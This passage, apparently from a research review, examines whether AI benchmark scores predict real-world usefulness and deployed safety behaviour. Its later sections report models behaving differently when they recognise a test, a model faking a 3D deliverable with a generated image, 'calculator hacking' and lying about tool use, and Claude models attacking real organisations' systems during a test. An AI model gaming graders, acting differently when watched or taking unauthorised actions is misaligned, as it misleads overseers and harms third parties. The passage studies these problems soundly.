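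| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. The first four benchmarks in the table correlated with general ability at least that strongly. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with ability more strongly than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it.

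A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for safety. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers, which benefits patients whether or not anyone set out to make it safer. But the correlation undermines a claim that special safety work produced the improvement. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have one. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality.

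The correlation can also depend on how a test turns answers into a score. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But on two-option questions, the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24. Lower is better on this common measure, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

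### Newer studies of safety benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They confirmed the problem with BBQ, finding that its accuracy rankings resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

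They also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks with similar formats sometimes agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. The word "bias", for example, may cover several different tendencies. A good result on one bias test is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, even if neither test is related to general ability.

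*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests of agent safety. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Scores on its headline metric correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU scores. Another flaw in the headline metric is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

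Their work also shows how unreliable small samples are. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another test, AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between caution and good judgement. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. If two tests are unrelated, the rank correlation across seven models has a standard deviation of about 0.41, so values like −0.64 are not very unusual.

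General ability correlated with some kinds of good conduct but not others. In Wang and colleagues' data, models with better knowledge scores completed more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Scores on tests of nearly the same behaviour were correlated. After adjusting for knowledge, the correlation between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks was 0.72, although with 19 models the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

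### Why training for test A may not help on test B

Benchmark scores can rise together because larger and newer models tend to do better on most tests. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase with age, but giving a child larger shoes won't improve their vocabulary.

A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose each model's scores are

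score on A = G + a

score on B = G + b

where G is an ability that both tests share, and a and b are independent strengths specific to each test. If G varies four times as much across models as a or b does (in variance), the correlation between the tests is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A buyer who sees that one model is 10 points ahead of another on A should expect it to be about 8 points ahead on B.

A developer who raises a model's score on test A by 10 points can't assume that its score on test B will rise too. The score on B also rises by 10 if a larger training run raised the model's general ability, G, but it stays the same if the model only practised A's style of question. The correlation of 0.8 is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to predict whether B will rise.

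Earlier experiments include examples of the second case. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of MBPP programming problems, its score on the closely related HumanEval fell by six points. The Brier score is a milder example. Across models, it follows accuracy almost perfectly, but a developer can improve one model's Brier score by correcting its overconfidence without making the model more accurate.

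To find out whether training for test A also improves scores on test B, a developer has to train one model for A and test it on B. A fair comparison would be a copy of the same model given an equal amount of training on something unrelated to A.

Practice for A eventually makes the buyer's prediction worse as well. If some developers practise much more than others, a will vary more across models. If a came to vary as much as G, the correlation between A and B would fall from 0.8 to about 0.63, and a 10-point lead on A would predict a lead of only 5 points on B.

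## Do high scores predict useful results in practice?

In early 2025, the best AI models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. That spring, experienced programmers in a trial took longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

A benchmark can differ from the work it represents in who judges the result, what the job includes, who operates the model and what software the model runs in. Most studies of these differences find that scores overstate usefulness, but some evidence suggests the opposite.

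### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A SWE-bench grader accepts a patch (a proposed code change) if it passes the hidden tests. In a real project, one of the maintainers responsible for the code also has to accept it. In a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five AI models. The benchmark's grader had accepted 265 of these patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

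Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. According to METR, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

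METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because the calculation treats the 68% baseline as exact. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points. The published gaps before and after adjustment (34.9 and 24.2 points) imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23%. The adjusted gap would therefore be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look too large. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

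Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the grader should have failed them. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, which the grader was not designed to check.

Benchmark scores also rose faster than maintainers' acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but this result is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend went the other way.

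The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The models also had only one attempt at each patch, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Complaints about style are probably among the easiest to fix by revising. METR claims only that a reader who took the models' scores literally would have expected too much, not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

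METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found that it had wrongly rejected valid work on only one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate in METR's sample could be as high as 19%. This is compatible with the much higher rate of flawed items (59.4%) in OpenAI's audit, which covered only items that its model often failed. OpenAI also checked whether a test could reject a valid solution, while METR checked whether it had done so. An overly strict test makes no difference to a patch that is wrong anyway. OpenAI's examples came from pylint, SymPy and Django, none of which were among the three projects that METR covered.

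### Developers with and without AI

In a 2025 trial, METR measured how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks from their own projects. The developers listed the tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The data came from February to June 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows that a model can do well on a coding benchmark and still slow down people who know their code well.

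METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but the bigger problem is that the second trial left out some developers and tasks. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

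Suppose AI cuts the time by 4% on the tasks that developers submit and by 50% on those they hold back, and the held-back tasks would take up 30% of their working hours without AI. The trial would measure a 4% saving, but the overall saving would be 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%.

Nobody knows the true speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) started from an overall speed-up of 6% and raised it to about 20% by adjusting for tasks and developers missing from the data. Its author deliberately chose values that favoured high speed-ups, so 20% shows how much the missing tasks and developers might matter and is not a best guess.

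Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then could not say how long the first task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, such as more documentation. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Benchmark scores had risen a lot between the two trials, and usefulness apparently rose too, but the second trial can't show whether the two rose in proportion.

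### Two models that tied on benchmarks

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

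Staff then graded the work against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The table compares these scores with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Round | Model | Benchmark index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
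| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a 17-point gap between two models with nearly the same score on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect a contractor to.

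In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A model has no chance to make this mistake in most benchmarks, because someone else has already set up the experiment correctly. In November, models also tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

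A 17-point gap on only 11 tasks could be partly luck. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The gap also appears in one employer's work. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the same month, although they considered it bad at software engineering. A company choosing between these two models would learn more from testing them on ten of its own tasks than from either ranking.

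### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

The studies so far tested models working alone or with experts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary people do when they use them. Bean also led *Measuring what Matters*, the study of construct validity described earlier. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home.

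When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming conditions.

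In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, well below 94.9%, partly because participants left out important details. Participants included only about half of those correct suggestions in their answers. The models had often listed several possibilities, and participants had trouble telling which were right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

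The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results predicted poorly how real people would do. A test conversation is therefore realistic only if the simulated user behaves like a real one.

The participants were acting out a written scenario, whereas real patients know more about their own symptoms but may be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions before they answer. A higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that they ask better questions, because an exam question already includes the facts a doctor would have to ask for.

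### The same model in a chat window

Testers usually reach a model through its API, a connection that lets their software send it requests directly. Most people use a website or an app, which adds hidden instructions and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both the API and the chatbot interface to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They repeated each question five times, sent the paired requests within seconds of each other, and turned off memory and other personalisation.

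Averaged over nine benchmarks, scores were 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chat window, with a standard error of 1.1 points. All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Some individual gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model takes the user's side regardless of the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the chat window.

The systems also ranked differently in chat than through the API. The rank correlation between the two sets of results averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores fell between 92% and 96%. When scores are that close, the order might also change between two sets of API runs, so the chat interface may not account for all of the difference. Either way, a small lead on an API leaderboard is weak evidence of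 which chatbot will answer better.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat window, but hardly changed the average gap in accuracy. Differences in the models' randomness and reasoning settings didn't explain the gap either. The companies don't disclose exactly which model version the chat window uses, so some of the gap may come from different models. Whatever the cause, the gap affects users who get the worse answers.

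The experiment also differed from normal use because the researchers disabled web search in ChatGPT and Claude and asked Gemini not to use it. Many people leave search on, and on factual questions search could more than make up for a loss of three or four points. The study shows that API scores don't carry over reliably, but typical users may not always get worse results than those scores suggest.

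### Hurricane forecasts

AI weather models have moved from tests to practical use much more successfully. Google DeepMind tested its cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024 before releasing its forecasts to the public in June 2025. In *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), the company reported that the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of a leading European physics-based model.

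The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models that same month, so the 2025 season was a live test. In *Google's new weather model impressed during its first hurricane season*, Berger (2025) reports that DeepMind's model had an average five-day error of 165 nautical miles (306 km) in the Atlantic, compared with 360 nautical miles (667 km) for the main US physics-based model.

In the 2026 season, DeepMind's model was compared with the center's official forecasts, which experts write after looking at many models. This was a harder test than beating a model that was having a bad year. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and had about matched them on storm strength. The 30% is uncertain because part of one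 season contains few storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors. But results from two live seasons now agree with the tests on past data. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the center ranks the model among its best tools.

In this case, the test and the job were almost the same. In both, the model receives the current state of the atmosphere and predicts where a storm will be, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Forecasters don't have to phrase a question well or judge which of several suggestions is right. Each new storm also provides data that no developer could have trained on.

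Forecasts can also be checked objectively within days, although this doesn't make them more accurate. If DeepMind's model had failed on live storms, that would have been clear before the end of its first season. By contrast, a maintainer may need months to find out that a patch has made the code harder to change, and someone who takes bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad.

Prediction systems can do well in tests and still perform poorly in practice. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a sepsis warning system from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. The system had done well in internal tests, but an outside study found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. A hospital's patients and record-keeping can differ from those in the developer's data, whereas the physics behind weather forecasts stays the same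 from year to year. Sepsis predictions are also harder to score than forecasts of a storm's position, because the diagnosis depends partly on a doctor's judgement and early treatment can change the outcome.

The sepsis system is one of 28 cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected from education, healthcare, software and law. They were looking for gaps between benchmarks and usefulness, so their cases show that such gaps occur in several fields but not how common they are. The hurricane model is also a single example, a success chosen because its results are unusually well documented.

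A good forecast is only part of what people need, because someone still has to decide whom to warn or evacuate. A smaller error in kilometres doesn't by itself show that fewer people were hurt.

### Tests made from paid work

Most jobs don't produce a result as clear as a storm's position, so some benchmarks rely on professionals to judge whole pieces of work. The first results from two of these benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, differed greatly.

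For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same field then compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the person's in 47.6% of comparisons.

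The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, a few weeks after GDPval, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

Both figures are the share of work on which AI matched a professional, but they cover different kinds of work, so neither represents professional work in general. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and many call for a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Many of the freelance projects require long work in specialised graphical software.

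Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They would rather test the fields where the strongest models will matter most, as GDPx does. This is sensible for tracking the most advanced models but poor for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect. Realistic tasks also don't ensure that a benchmark measures anything new, since GDPval and three similar benchmarks did not form a separate factor in Zhu's analysis.

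Having experts judge every piece of work is slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which a model compares the work of other models in pairs. The scores are on an Elo scale, like Chatbot Arena's. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 1,932, which put it in first place in June 2026. The score can be used to estimate how often Fable 5 would beat another model on the list, but it doesn't measure how often an employer would accept its work.

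An automated judge is especially risky for that second question. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build one for the Remote Labor Index. The developers adjusted the judge until the overall success rate it gave a group of earlier models matched the rate from human judges, then tried it on two newer models.

| Models | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, automated judge |
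|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the newer models' success rates by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't show that model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software, a skill that today's agents lack.

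Human judges have since found that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent less than eight months earlier. Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects, Opus 4.8 on 20 and GPT-5.5 on 15. Fable 5's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between the other two is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5.

Part of the rise came from the test setup rather than from better models. The newer models ran in better harnesses, in which a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also costs more to run, so it had a budget of $150 for each project, while the others had $50. Someone who uses Fable 5 without this harness and budget might see a lower success rate.

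METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, is a poor guide to which freelance projects an agent can finish. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as the time a person would need rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### When a low score hides useful work

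The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for work that falls just short of a professional's. Suppose a project takes a designer ten hours, and an AI's failed attempt takes one hour to check and three to repair. The designer saves six hours, although the benchmark records a failure. If checking and repairs took twelve hours, the designer would lose two hours, and the benchmark would still record a failure. Readers can't tell from a success rate of 15.8% which case is more common.

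A test can also understate how useful models are because its makers remove tasks that models already do well. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. The remaining tasks are good for detecting further progress, but the finding that no model met the standard on any of them does not mean the models were useless to Epoch AI.

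Scoring only a single attempt is another limit, because feedback can improve the work. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent improved the freelance work, and a person who knows what the client wants could probably give better criticism. Some benchmarks, such as those OpenAI audited, also have overly strict graders that mark some correct work as wrong.

Evidence from inside an AI company suggests large productivity gains but doesn't measure them directly. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion. The inference assumes that a line of code does as much, and is worth as much, as before. If the agents write twice as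 many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in finished work. This is plausible, since verbose code was one reason METR's maintainers gave for rejecting patches.

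## Does behaviour in safety tests match behaviour in deployment?

A test of a model's conduct estimates a rate, such as how often the model will lie over millions of conversations. One honest answer is weak evidence of that rate, whereas repairing a difficult bug once shows that a model can do it. The rate depends on which situations the model encounters and how it interprets them.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 10% of tasks that involve shared storage, and in one in 100,000 other tasks. If a tenth of its real tasks involve shared storage, its overall failure rate is

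0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.001% ≈ 1%

The same agent would have a rate of 5% on a test set in which half the tasks involve shared storage, and 0.001% on one with no such tasks.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about

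p = 3 / n

A system that passes all of 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Even then, the limit applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble real ones. The file-deleting agent has a 99% chance of passing all 1,000 tests if none of them involve shared storage. The tester would report a limit of 0.3%, but the agent would fail in about 1% of real tasks, or 10,000 times in a million.

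### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Even a representative set of prompts can give misleading results if the model recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in deployment. Testers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested, reading its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed transcripts from tests and from real use to 12 models and asked which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

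These figures depend on where the real transcripts come from. All six models in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of source could change the models' ranking. Asking also alerts the model to the possibility of a test, so the researchers treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly.

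In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared three measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One came from asking a separate copy of the model a direct question, and the other two came from reading the model's reasoning.

| Material | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning discusses grading or oversight |
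|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the tests when asked, often from obvious cues such as an exam-style question, but it mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in at most about a quarter of cases. Reading a model's reasoning therefore misses many tests the model could recognise, though the table can't show how many of these it had noticed while working.

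Developers have reported that models mention being tested more often over time. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits in 2025, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic later reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for previous models. Anthropic also withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model had often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

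Internal signals can reveal awareness that a model doesn't express. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal signals suggested that the model was aware of being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The figures per turn are lower, since a transcript has many turns. Internal signals alone indicated awareness in 6.5% of turns, the model's words alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Internal signals were therefore present in only about a quarter of the turns where the model's words indicated awareness. Either the internal method misses many cases, or some of the remarks don't reflect what was happening inside the model.

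Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. In every model, an internal signal could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance, but it barely predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test (correlation below 0.19). The low correlation is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than it seems, because all the prompts in that comparison came from one honesty benchmark and the models mentioned a test in at most 6.1% of their answers, which left little variation to predict.

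### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Comparing answers that mention a test with those that don't can't show whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, because an implausible scenario might cause both the mention and the safer behaviour. Researchers have to change the model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes too.

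Anthropic weakened internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This suggests that awareness of being tested had been making the model look safer. But a signal for suspicious content may also help a model avoid harm in real use, so weakening it could have removed more than the model's awareness of the test.

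*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, used a simpler method. It added a note to each prompt saying that this was a test of the model's behaviour, and the bias fell greatly. If the models had already been hiding their bias because they suspected a test, the note should have made little difference. Unstated suspicion therefore probably did not distort the results without the note very much, but the experiment shows that a model can behave better when it knows it is being tested.

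Other experiments found little or no effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models and saw at most small changes in the models' answers. Editing a remark may not change whether the model recognises the test, which could explain part of the difference in results. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* changed the internal signals of several open models and found that the effect on safety varied by model.

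The effect of awareness also depends on what kind of test the model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability than when it described a test of its limits. Awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If a model often recognises that it is being tested, there is reason to doubt its safety score, but there is no standard way to correct the score.

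### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid both artificial prompts and recognisable tests by reusing real conversations. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, from users who allowed this, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation after a user's message and had a new model, not yet released, write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model, so the team could compare the misbehaviour it had forecast with what occurred. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

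When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. The forecasts were less consistent. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
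| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast anticipated a threefold rise in lying about tools, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But it was wrong by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

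Before seeing the results, the team predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than a forecast of no change from the previous model. It was not more accurate over all 20 categories. It was closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those categories.

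Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes that both methods covered. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, correctly predicted 7. Three of its six misses were on extremism, where it had found no failures in any model and so could not show a rise or a fall.

The team improved the simulation and revised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in April 2026, after the model's release but before looking at the results used to check the forecasts. It later corrected errors in the comparison data, after which the simulation outperformed the difficult conversations in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8.

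Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, some rates still differed greatly from those in real use. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the cause was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. They have since fixed that difference, so later forecasts may be better.

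A close match between forecast and observation also doesn't prove that either figure is right, because the same grader produced both, and any lie it can't detect would be missing from both.

### Harms that past conversations can't reveal

Reusing conversations can expose problems that nobody wrote a test for. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. It might also have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, if the reviewing model had classified flattery as a fault. However, calculator hacking was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the review.

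Rare harms are much harder to find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its review would notice any new problem that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A problem that affects one reply in 100,000 would appear about seven times in that sample, so the review might miss it. In a billion replies, the same problem would occur about 10,000 times.

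Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model has new abilities. The sample left out business accounts, programming agents and chats with attached files. The model also wrote only one reply in each conversation, so the test could miss harm that builds up over a long exchange. In its own comparison of the two methods, OpenAI says that traditional tests are better for rare but severe risks, which it wants to be sure of covering.

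In September 2026, OpenAI used a similar simulation for a new model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with a planted opportunity to cheat, Astra never cheated, while Sol usually did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra's reasoning discussed grading in at least half of those attempts. This objection considerably weakens the second result, but it weakens the first less because those tasks came from real work. OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

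### When models treated real systems as a simulation

Testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In 2026, Claude models caused serious real-world harm while describing the situation as a simulation.

Anthropic published its assessment of four such incidents in September. In each, a model was told during a cybersecurity test that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models then broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete the test. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

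In July, Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation because it relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Mythos 5 had seen strong evidence that the systems were real and had explained it away. Other copies of the model that were shown pieces of this evidence in isolation were much more likely to read them as real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

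The models' mistakes varied. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns. This kind of harm can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

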